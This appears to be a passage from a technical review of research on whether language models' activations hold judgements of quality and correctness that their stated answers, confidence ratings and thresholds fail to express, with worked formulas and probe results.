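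Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the translating components, which they think become more selective in larger models. They point out that adjusting the activations along a single direction still changes the output in cases where inserting the whole pattern doesn't. But they had said beforehand that the insertion should have no effect if the final components do the actual judging. Their explanation can fit whether or not the insertion works, so the failures give it little support. The case for one evaluation shared between formats is therefore strong for Qwen2.5-7B and much weaker for the other four models.

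That single direction can also be used to measure quality. Feldhus and colleagues found it by intervening on the model, without training on human scores, although the contrasting texts came from labelled datasets. For most combinations of model and task, its rank correlation with the reference ratings was within a few points of that of a probe trained on the full set of labels. It was most useful for preferences between chatbot answers, where there were too few examples to train a good probe. On that task, it beat the prompted rating in four of the five models. For one-to-five-star reviews, where the question and the labels use the same scale, the probability-weighted rating was still better.

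## Whether the knowledge is hidden or the answer is badly calibrated

When a probe separates good answers from bad ones and the model's verdict does not, the gap alone doesn't show where the judgement was lost. It may form in the middle layers and never reach the output logits, in which case recovering it requires access to the activations. If the logits rank the cases correctly but the model still gives the same answer every time, anyone who can see the probabilities can recover it. The clearest tests of this use facts and logic, where the right answer is known.

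### Hidden knowledge of facts

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim an exact form. They ask a model a question with one right answer, collect many candidate answers, and score each candidate with some read-out $S$. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that read-out, is

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{incorrect})}{\text{number of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

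A $K$ of 1 means every correct wording scores higher than every wrong answer. The model has hidden knowledge if a read-out that uses its activations gives a higher average $K$ than any read-out that uses only its output probabilities.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal measure was a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions. The external measures were the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

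One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of writing the answer put three pairs in the right order, P(True) five, and the probe all eight.

The probe had the highest average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and question type. P(True) was always the best external read-out, and the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher in relative terms (0.7 instead of 0.5, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

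A badly placed threshold can't explain this gap, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change $K$. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465 and "Volvo" at 0.080, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate, yet its $K$ was 1. Comparing answers to the same question also prevents a probe from succeeding just by recognising easy questions.

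The comparison does favour the probe in other ways. The probe learned from labelled questions of the same four types, while P(True) had no examples to learn from. Ties also count as failures, and P(True) gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" 0.980. The definition requires the internal read-out to beat every possible external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. They showed that a trained internal read-out beats untrained external ones in models of up to 9 billion parameters, but not how much a better external read-out would recover.

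Later work suggests that much factual knowledge is hard to retrieve, even in stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to facts the model has stored but fails to recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning before answering helps models recall some of these facts, especially less capable models. A judge has an easier task because it is given the answer.

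### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested how much of the gap between a model's knowledge and its answers can be closed only with access to its activations. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. The arguments came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, which gave 600 valid conclusions. For each one, a language model wrote an invalid version with a single change of meaning, usually a negation. Some invalid versions kept the same words and only swapped two of the things mentioned.

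Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Reversing the order of the options made no difference. A linear probe on its activations, always tested on a logical structure it had not seen in training, reached an AUC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones, the probe's AUC was still 0.897.

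Part of this signal reflects how plausible the conclusion is, not whether it follows from the premises. A probe on activations from the conclusion without the premises scored 0.817, and 0.933 on negated conclusions. Invalid conclusions that swapped who did what to whom are a better test. On those, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model computes something about whether the conclusion follows.

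Villuri and colleagues then looked at the model's margin between YES and NO. Without training or access to activations, this margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, which is 83% of the way from chance to the probe's AUC.

### How a threshold hides a ranking

Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. A model that picks the more probable answer will answer YES whenever the margin is above 0, so it answers YES to all four and is right twice. But both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, so raising the threshold to 4 makes all four answers right without changing the margins.

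Qwen3-0.6B's margins for valid and invalid conclusions overlap, so no threshold classifies them all correctly. On average, the margins were 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, so an answer counted as YES only if YES had at least 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

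Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, has names for the two quantities involved. Sensitivity is how well a judge's evidence separates two kinds of case, and the criterion is where the judge sets the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $H$ is the share of valid cases the judge accepts, $F$ is the share of invalid cases it accepts, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If a model always says YES, $H$ and $F$ are both 1 and the formulas break down, so Villuri and colleagues computed $d'$ from the margins. It was 1.72, compared with 2.28 along the direction that the probe uses.

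If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow normal curves of equal width, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a normal curve below a given value. A $d'$ of 1.72 predicts an AUC of 0.888 and a best accuracy of 80.5%, close to the observed 0.887 and 81.0%. The fitted threshold is therefore about as good as any threshold could be for this ranking, and going further requires a better ranking.

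Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4% and moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The AUC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893), so the examples mostly shifted the margins relative to the threshold. They also reordered the margins somewhat (the rank correlation between before and after was 0.79). Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins can achieve, which suggests that reasoning added information.

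Villuri and colleagues repeated the test with five models, in 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order. The further the average margin was from zero, the lower the accuracy, with a rank correlation of –0.93. Part of this correlation is built into the test, because a model whose margins all fall on one side of zero always scores 50% when the test is balanced. A more informative result is that each model's AUC varied between prompts only one-eighth to one-half as much as its accuracy. However, the threshold depends heavily on the prompt, and one fitted to a particular wording worked only partly for others.

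The table shows how the results change with size within the Qwen3 family.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The larger models set the threshold about right. The 8-billion-parameter model's free answers did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's, mainly because 113 of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's remaining lead is small but probably real. The probe corrected about 52 of the 4-billion-parameter model's 82 mistakes but made about 30 new ones, so its overall accuracy was 95.0%.

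Qwen3-0.6B already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero after pretraining alone, so preference training did not create its bias towards YES. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a strong bias towards YES in some models and a strong bias in the opposite direction in others.

### Three diagnoses and a maze

Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the probe with the margin to find out why a model's answers carry no information.

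| Diagnosis | Probe | Margin | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly set threshold | High AUC | High AUC | One fitted number or a few examples will repair the answers |
| Judgement not reaching the output | High AUC | AUC near 0.5 | Only reading or editing the activations will help |
| No judgement present | Low AUC | Low AUC | Neither will help |

A low probe AUC is weaker evidence than the last row suggests, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

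They tested the method on a task where the model might have no judgement for it to find. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows moves such as three units left and two up, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. Each wrong position was the correct end of another ant's path, so the position alone didn't show whether it was right. A probe given only the position scored 0.500.

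Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. This is evidence that the method doesn't find hidden judgements everywhere. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. This fits the paper's main claim less well, because less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing reached the output.

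### Failures that a threshold cannot repair

The margin can also rank cases in reverse, which the three diagnoses don't cover. This happened when Villuri and colleagues asked for arbitrary letters, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%. Villuri and colleagues think the model formed the right judgement but connected it to the wrong letter.

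In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found reversed rankings with ordinary answers too. He asked six open-weight models, before and after post-training, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes and simple classifiers based on word sequences separated the texts well, but the models' answers often ranked them in reverse. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity ($d'$) by 0.34 on average. Laubrock points out that a badly set threshold can't explain rankings that are worse than chance.

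His pilot study with commercial models shows why the two failures should be separated. With every prompt he tried, four models labelled at most 16% of AI-written chat messages as AI. But their confidence ratings differed widely in how well they ranked the messages, with an AUC of 0.20–0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.69–0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6. A different threshold could have improved Opus's answers considerably, but not GPT-5.4-mini's.

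Laubrock also showed that a little training can determine whether a model ranks texts in the right order or in reverse. He added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook material, but they ranked chat messages in reverse. But in a separate test on whether negated statements are true, several pretrained models answered poorly, and post-training fixed their answers.

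In other cases, adjusting the threshold recovers only part of what a probe can read. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave Qwen3.5 models logic problems with three possible answers. In one test, the 9-billion-parameter model chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems. On a problem where "true" was correct, the log-probabilities were –6.18 for "false", –5.89 for "true" and –3.49 for "unknown". Yan and colleagues added 1.55 to every "false" score and 3.25 to every "true" score, which raised "true" to –2.64, the highest of the three. They chose these two numbers without using labels, by making the three answers about equally common on other problems. As few as 25 problems were enough to fit such corrections.

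This raised the model's accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2%, while a probe reached 83.0%, so the correction recovered about 54% of the probe's advantage over guessing. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it recovered only about 15%, raising accuracy to 38.1% while the probe reached 66.1%. Yan and colleagues conclude that in many apparent failures of reasoning, the internal logic is intact but hidden. That conclusion is too strong for these results, especially since the correction for the larger model fixed 371 wrong answers but also made 102 right answers wrong.

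Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, offer a different diagnosis. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. In late layers, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions, which suggests that the model's answers are not based on its best information. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the first probe was about 20 points more accurate than the answers given by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On tests of science knowledge, its advantage was close to zero.

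Part of this gap could still come from a bias towards or against particular answers. On a test of social bias where "undetermined" is right about half the time, Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time. An offset for that option might recover some of the lost accuracy, as it did for Yan and colleagues. A probe trained on TruthfulQA could also learn which kinds of option tend to be labelled correct.

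### What a claim of hidden judgement has to rule out

Many earlier claims about hidden knowledge come from studies where the model writes a free answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues tried this by having models write the conclusions. They compared the probes with a classifier that saw only ten features of the written answer, such as length, format and completeness. On new material, this classifier did slightly better than the probes when labels came from keyword matching (0.870 versus 0.856). For the 4-billion-parameter model, with careful labels, it did much better (0.947–0.970 versus 0.818–0.837). The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so a reader could see many of the errors without access to activations.

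Similarly, a probe may only detect that a question is hard, which predicts errors without showing that the model has assessed its answer. When Villuri and colleagues applied their probes just before the answer, four features of the problem, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, beat every probe. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that most studies predicting the success of a model's reasoning from activations do not control for difficulty. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for correctness added at most about 3 percentage points to what the prompt and the type of question already predicted. Comparing several answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, removes this problem.

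Crude labels can make a model seem to have an internal signal of correctness when it doesn't. Keyword matching had marked 15.7% of the written conclusions as correct, but two stronger models applying a strict standard marked only 5.5% correct. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on its wording and length. Activations carry that information, so a probe can predict the faulty labels, even on new problems, without detecting correctness. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the same problem with methods for detecting factual errors. On one dataset, the improbability of Mistral's answers predicted errors with an AUC of 0.852 when the labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, but only 0.584 when a model compared the meanings instead. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as far more complex methods.

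The test material also has to differ from the training material in the right way. Villuri and colleagues used each logical structure in 20 subject areas, so a random split would have put near-copies of the same argument in both sets. They held out whole structures instead. With student essays, the equivalent would be to hold out every essay on a given question, and preferably every essay from a given school.

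A probe that passes all these tests shows that the output lacks the judgement only if it also beats the model's own margin after the margin's threshold has been properly set. Comparing a probe with the raw answers alone would have made Qwen3-0.6B seem to have far more hidden judgement than it did.

### From valid conclusions to good writing

These results apply most directly to judges that decide whether an answer is acceptable. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested LLM judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. If we treat these limits as exact values, $H$ is 0.96 and $F$ is 0.75, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a criterion of –1.2. The judges could tell good feedback from bad to some extent, but they accepted most feedback of either kind. If their evidence followed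 normal curves of equal width, a neutral threshold would classify about 70% of each kind correctly.

If all a researcher needs is the overall share of good answers, there is no need to move the threshold. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share the judge accepts, $q_1$ is the share of good answers it recognises, and $q_0$ is the share of bad answers it recognises. Suppose a judge with $q_1 = 0.96$ and $q_0 = 0.25$ accepts 80% of a set of answers. The estimated share of good answers is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%. The correction doesn't show which answers are good, and with a judge this lenient, an error of one point in $\hat p$ moves the estimate by almost five points.

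A constant offset matters much less when a judge compares two texts, because averaging over both orders of the texts removes it. Such an offset can explain inflated scores, but not the below-chance verdicts that Mukherjee and Sitaram found on LLMBar-adversarial, where the judge's output ranks many worse answers above better ones.

Quality also has no single correct threshold. A conclusion either follows from its premises or it doesn't, but an essay that is good enough for a school exam may not be good enough for a magazine. Setting the threshold at the median assumes that half the essays should pass, which is itself a judgement about standards.

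The best threshold may also differ between kinds of text. Suppose a judge's margins are 3 for a good short essay and 1 for a weak one, and 6 for a good long essay and 4 for a weak one. A threshold of 2 works for the short essays and a threshold of 5 for the long ones, but no single threshold classifies more than three of the four correctly. The judge ranks the essays correctly within each length, but in the combined set the weak long essay ranks above the good short one because the long essays' margins are offset upward. A probe could correct this by learning to take length into account.

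Noisy labels make it harder to tell the diagnoses apart. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that human raters on MT-Bench agree with each other only 64.6% of the time. With labels like these, it would take a very large sample to detect a difference as small as the 0.008 between the probe and the margin in the 8-billion-parameter model. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their results hold on natural tasks with noisy labels.

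The control for visible features is also harder to apply to writing. In the logic task, a signal that comes from the conclusion alone is a shortcut, because validity depends on the premises. In an essay, all the evidence of quality is in the text, and clear sentences are part of what makes it good. Researchers can remove the influence of length or formatting, but they have to decide which other features count as superficial. They could get firmer labels by copying the design of the logic task, taking a good essay and adding a single flaw, such as a contradiction or a paragraph in the wrong place. This would show whether the margin reflects known flaws as well as a probe does, but only for the kinds of flaw that someone thought to add.

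## What a model registers about its own answers

When a model answers a question instead of judging an existing text, researchers can read its activations before there is an answer to assess. For example, if someone asks which country the town of Hungerford is in, researchers can read the model's activations at the last token of the question, at each token as it writes "United Kingdom", at the line break after the answer, and again when someone asks how sure it is. They can use the first reading only to predict how good the answer will be, but they can use the later ones to assess a particular answer.

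Nearly all the studies below measure whether an answer is correct, because that is easy to check. Correctness is only one part of quality, since an essay with no false statements can still be dull.

### Forecasts from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of a question, let it answer, and checked the answer. Their probe needs only two averages, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ for the questions that the model went on to answer correctly and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ for the others. The score of a new question with activations $h$ is

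$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is high when the activations lie on the side of the questions that the model got right.

The researchers fitted this probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other sets. They compared it with the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and with a classifier given only the question's text, as encoded by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives each method's AUC, averaged over the six models.

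| Questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Outside GSM8K, the probe outperformed stated confidence in every case except Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where stated confidence reached 0.913 and the probe 0.835. However, stated confidence was often a weak baseline. For two of the smaller models, it had an AUC of about 0.50 on most sets, as would happen if they gave nearly the same number every time.

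The same probe worked on sums like "5 plus 2", so numbers alone don't explain its failure on GSM8K. Probes fitted on each dataset did reasonably well on new questions from that dataset, so the activations do help predict whether the model will answer a word problem correctly, but this information seems to lie in a different direction from the one for trivia. Any such probe is probably limited, because a model can understand a long problem and still make a mistake in the fourth step that nobody could foresee from the question.

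### Does the probe only recognise easy questions?

These probes may only detect how hard a question is. Comparing several answers to the same question can't rule this out, because these probes give the same forecast whatever the model goes on to write.

The best available check is a classifier trained on the question text, and its results are mixed. On TriviaQA, where it was trained, it beat the probe for five of the six models, so the wording of a trivia question predicts success at least as well as the activations do. The probe did better on the other datasets, but there the classifier was at a disadvantage. It had learned which trivia topics are difficult, which doesn't help with arithmetic, where a rule as simple as counting digits might have worked. The results show that the signal in the activations carries over to new kinds of question much better than the signal in the text does,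 but they don't show that the text lacks the information needed to predict success.

Familiarity may be what carries over. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. In several models, the questions answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores. A model trained on a lot of text about someone usually gets the birth year right, and the amount of text varies by model, so familiarity is more than general difficulty. But familiarity is not an assessment of the answer. Among the questions Mistral got wrong, the one about A. A. Milne had one of the highest scores, though the answer was off by ten years.

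A stricter test would use questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, and check whether each model's probe predicts whether that model answered correctly. General difficulty could not explain success, because both models answer the same questions.

### Code that does not exist yet

Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *PreMaQ*, made a comparison of this kind and also went beyond correctness to ask how easy a program would be to maintain. Code that passes all its tests can still be hard to change. Four open-weight models of 7 to 27 billion parameters wrote Python programs for 2,695 tasks. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict two scores for each program from the model's activations at the end of the task description, before the model wrote any code.

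The first score counts problems that Pylint, a program that checks code without running it, finds per statement:

$$\text{CSS} = \max\left(0,\; 10 - 10 \times \frac{5E + W + R + C}{S}\right)$$

Here $E$, $W$, $R$ and $C$ are the numbers of errors, warnings, suggested restructurings and convention violations, and $S$ is the number of statements. The second measure, the Maintainability Index, runs from 0 to 100 and falls as a program gets longer, denser and more branched.

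On new tasks from the same benchmark, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the first score and 0.65 with the second. For the share of tests passed, the correlation was only 0.32. On a benchmark left out of training, the correlations fell to 0.22 and 0.52.

Some of this success comes from the task. A program's Maintainability Index drops by almost nine points when both its number of lines and its volume of symbols double, even if the longer program is just as well written. Any model will get a low score on a task that needs a long program, and a predictor can learn which tasks need one.

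Wakamatsu and colleagues' second experiment largely removes this problem. They took the 1,534 tasks that at least two of the models had solved, and used the predictions to choose which model's program to keep for each task. Since the programs being compared were all for the same task, its difficulty alone could not determine the choice. On a scale where a random choice scores 0% and the best possible choice 100%, always picking the model with the best average scored 17.2%. Choosing by predictions from the task's text scored 49.6%, by predictions from activations 59.5%, and by predictions from both together 60.7%.

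So most of the useful information was in the task description, once the predictor had learned how each model tends to handle such tasks. The activations added about ten points. A single small model encoded the text, and a stronger one might narrow the gap. Both scores are also mechanical, and Wakamatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores leave out readability, which is closer to what a programmer means by good code.

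### While the model writes

Once the model starts writing, each token of its answer gives another chance to detect whether the answer is correct. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) looked for where correctness is easiest to detect in Qwen3.5-9B, and repeated the work on Gemma 4. Their detector, BEATRICE, combines hidden activations, token probabilities, the size and effect of what each layer adds, and the pattern of attention between question and answer. They trained it on questions that require combining several facts.

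For Qwen, BEATRICE had an AUC of 0.84 on new questions of the same kind and 0.81–0.92 on three sets of simpler questions. When the prompt also included passages with the relevant evidence, the figures rose to 0.93 and 0.90–0.95. Adding the other three kinds of input to the hidden activations never raised the AUC by more than 0.02, although the gains on the unfamiliar sets were consistent.

To locate the signal, Liu and colleagues retrained the detector with one part of its input blanked out at a time. Removing the answer's tokens hurt performance most, and they conclude that the signal is concentrated there. But the AUC fell by only about 0.02 with passages and 0.01 without them, and the detector still reached about 0.83 without passages. Some features at the question's tokens record attention from the answer, so the detector still had some information about the answer. Even so, much of the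 signal BEATRICE uses after the answer must already be available from the question.

Classifiers given only the text scored within a few points of BEATRICE on familiar questions but well below it on the hardest unfamiliar ones. On TriviaQA without passages, a method that works without using the model's internals beat BEATRICE, with an AUC of 0.92 compared with 0.87. It asks the model the same question ten more times and checks whether the answers agree.

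These results leave open how much the activations add to the model's own output probabilities. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured this for a simpler target, how badly a model predicts each next token of a text. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the prediction error. Controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the activations reduced the correlation to 0.289. Also controlling for how spread out the probabilities are, which is close to what the self-certainty measure captures, reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal.

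The remainder also depends on the model. It was present in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but not in the 3- or 8-billion one. In Pythia, a family of models that share one training procedure, it was about 0.10 in models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads and 0.21–0.38 in the others. In one of the models with a small remainder, Carmichael found that the signal was present early in training but disappeared while the model's predictions kept improving. A probe that works on one model may therefore fail on another. His target is also far from the quality of an answer, because an unexpected word can be an excellent one.

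### The line break after the answer

The line break after an answer is a convenient place to look for a model's assessment of that answer, because the answer is complete but no one has yet asked the model to judge it.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced stated confidence to the first position after the answer by editing activations and blocking attention between positions. It found that the model gathers information from the answer's tokens, stores it at that position, and retrieves it when someone asks for a confidence rating. The stored activations also explained a good deal of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities could not.

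In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same signal helps a model find its mistakes. They call the position PANL, for "post-answer newline". Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. It then saw its own answer again, said whether that answer was correct, and gave a second one.

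They start from a theory about human confidence. If the signal that picks an answer is also the only signal of confidence, they argue, the chosen answer always looks best and the model can never conclude that it is wrong. Detecting errors would need a second, partly separate evaluation, much as people can recognise that a name they have just recalled is wrong. This argument is too strong, and the measurements are better evidence for a second evaluation. An answer can be the most probable one at 20%, and a model with only that number could still conclude that the answer is probably wrong.

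Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so its threshold was very lenient, although it could tell the two apart fairly well ($d' = 1.67$). Stated confidence and token probabilities predicted about equally well whether an answer was right, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.76. Token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would reject (0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737. A probe at PANL reached 0.96 in one analysis and 0.89 in another.

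In the last result, the probe predicts the verdict the model will give about its own answer, not whether the answer is right. Its score also correlated at 0.91 with the margin behind that verdict. This suggests that the verdict has largely formed by the time the answer ends, before the model reaches the request to check it. The result is good evidence that the model makes a judgement before it explains one, but it doesn't show that this judgement is more accurate than what the model later says.

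### Which mistakes can the model repair?

The second answers raised Gemma's accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not it had rejected the first. The probe at PANL predicted which changes would succeed with an AUC of 0.614, while stated confidence (0.524) and the margin of the verdict (0.531) were close to chance.

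That effect is real but weak, and it rests on 856 cases. Kumaran and colleagues found much higher values in other settings. The AUC was 0.774 for Qwen 2.5 7B on its own trivia answers, and 0.81–0.86 when Gemma had to replace wrong answers that the researchers had planted. But success in that second test depends mostly on whether the model knows the answer, which probes can partly predict from the question. On MNLI, where the model says whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the AUC was 0.862. But with only three possible labels, the first wrong answer already narrows down what the second is likely to be.

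They did test the simpler explanation for Gemma's own answers. They used a separate probe to estimate whether Gemma knew the answer to each question, and PANL still improved the predictions after they accounted for this estimate. They also report that the direction for rejecting an answer is nearly perpendicular to the direction for knowing one, but this adds little because almost any two directions in a 5,376-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

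### Restoring and removing the signal

To test whether PANL affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages on 1,000 questions, so that Gemma was checking an answer it could no longer read. Its $d'$ for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Then they restored the original activations at one position in one layer and let the model continue.

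Restoring PANL at layer 30 of 62 brought $d'$ back to 0.89, recovering about 74% of what Gemma had lost. Restoring either the answer's last token at layer 15 or the prompt's last token at layer 35 recovered all of it. This order fits a judgement that starts at the answer, collects at the line break, and reaches the end of the prompt before the verdict. A probe could also read the verdict at the token after PANL, but restoring that token's activations had no effect, so being able to read the information there did not mean the model was using it.

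In the reverse experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at PANL with an average and left everything else alone, and the verdicts hardly changed. Doing the same at the answer's last token wiped out error detection in the early and middle layers. Replacing both did more damage than replacing the last token alone, with a $d'$ of 0.31 instead of 0.82 at layer 27. Information at PANL is thus enough to support the verdict but not necessary, because the answer's last token carries much of the same information.

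As with Mukherjee and Sitaram's edits, restoring PANL puts back everything stored there, possibly including the answer itself, and later layers might then evaluate it. The results for Qwen followed the same pattern.

### Does the model have special access to itself?

If a model's stated confidence draws on an internal assessment, the model should have information about itself that an outsider lacks. Accurate confidence alone can't show this, because a good judge of trivia will spot wrong answers whoever wrote them. Testing for it requires a comparison with another, very similar model.

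Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this comparison with 21 open-weight models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares how probable the model finds the two sentences,

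$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

and the prompted measure is the model's margin when someone asks it which sentence is better English, averaged over both orders. If model A has special access to itself, its prompted answers should predict A's own direct preferences better than they predict those of a near-twin, for example a model that differs from A only in the random numbers used to start its training.

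The first experiment found that models had no advantage in reporting their own probabilities. A model's answers and its probabilities were both accurate, but the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would suggest. A second experiment, in which models chose the more likely next word, gave the same result, including for nonsense sentences with no right answer.

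The prompted answers were more accurate than the direct comparison in models of 70 billion parameters or more, but they aren't a report of the model's own probabilities. This agrees with Kumaran and colleagues, who found that stated confidence reflects something other than token probabilities. Neither group tested whether another model, shown Gemma's answers, could predict Gemma's mistakes just as well. Grammar is also a small part of what makes a text good, and Song and colleagues note that larger commercial models might give a different result. They also note that earlier studies did find signs of self-knowledge, at least one of them after training models to predict their own behaviour.

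### Acting on stated confidence

A number that a model gives for its confidence would mean more if its decisions depended on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models either answer a question or decline. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost $\lambda$ points, and declining scored zero. With confidence $c$, answering is worthwhile on average only if

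$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a mistake loses one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. That threshold rises to 91% if a mistake loses ten points, and to 99% if it loses a hundred.

The models, commercial and open-weight systems from 2025, almost never declined to answer, however high the penalty, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence changed very little. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, the ten models' decisions agreed with the rule between 12% and 62% of the time when the penalty for a mistake was at least ten points. The models' stated confidence also stayed the same as penalties rose. This is appropriate, because the penalty has no bearing on whether an answer is right, though Wang and colleagues count it against the models.

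They conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. A program that applied the rule to the stated confidence improved every model's result, raising GPT-5-nano from –0.69 to –0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from –0.52 to –0.17 on a scale adjusted for the penalty. But a model that declined every question would have scored zero, which is better than all ten. On questions this hard, the models' confidence was also too inflated to rely on. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 points.

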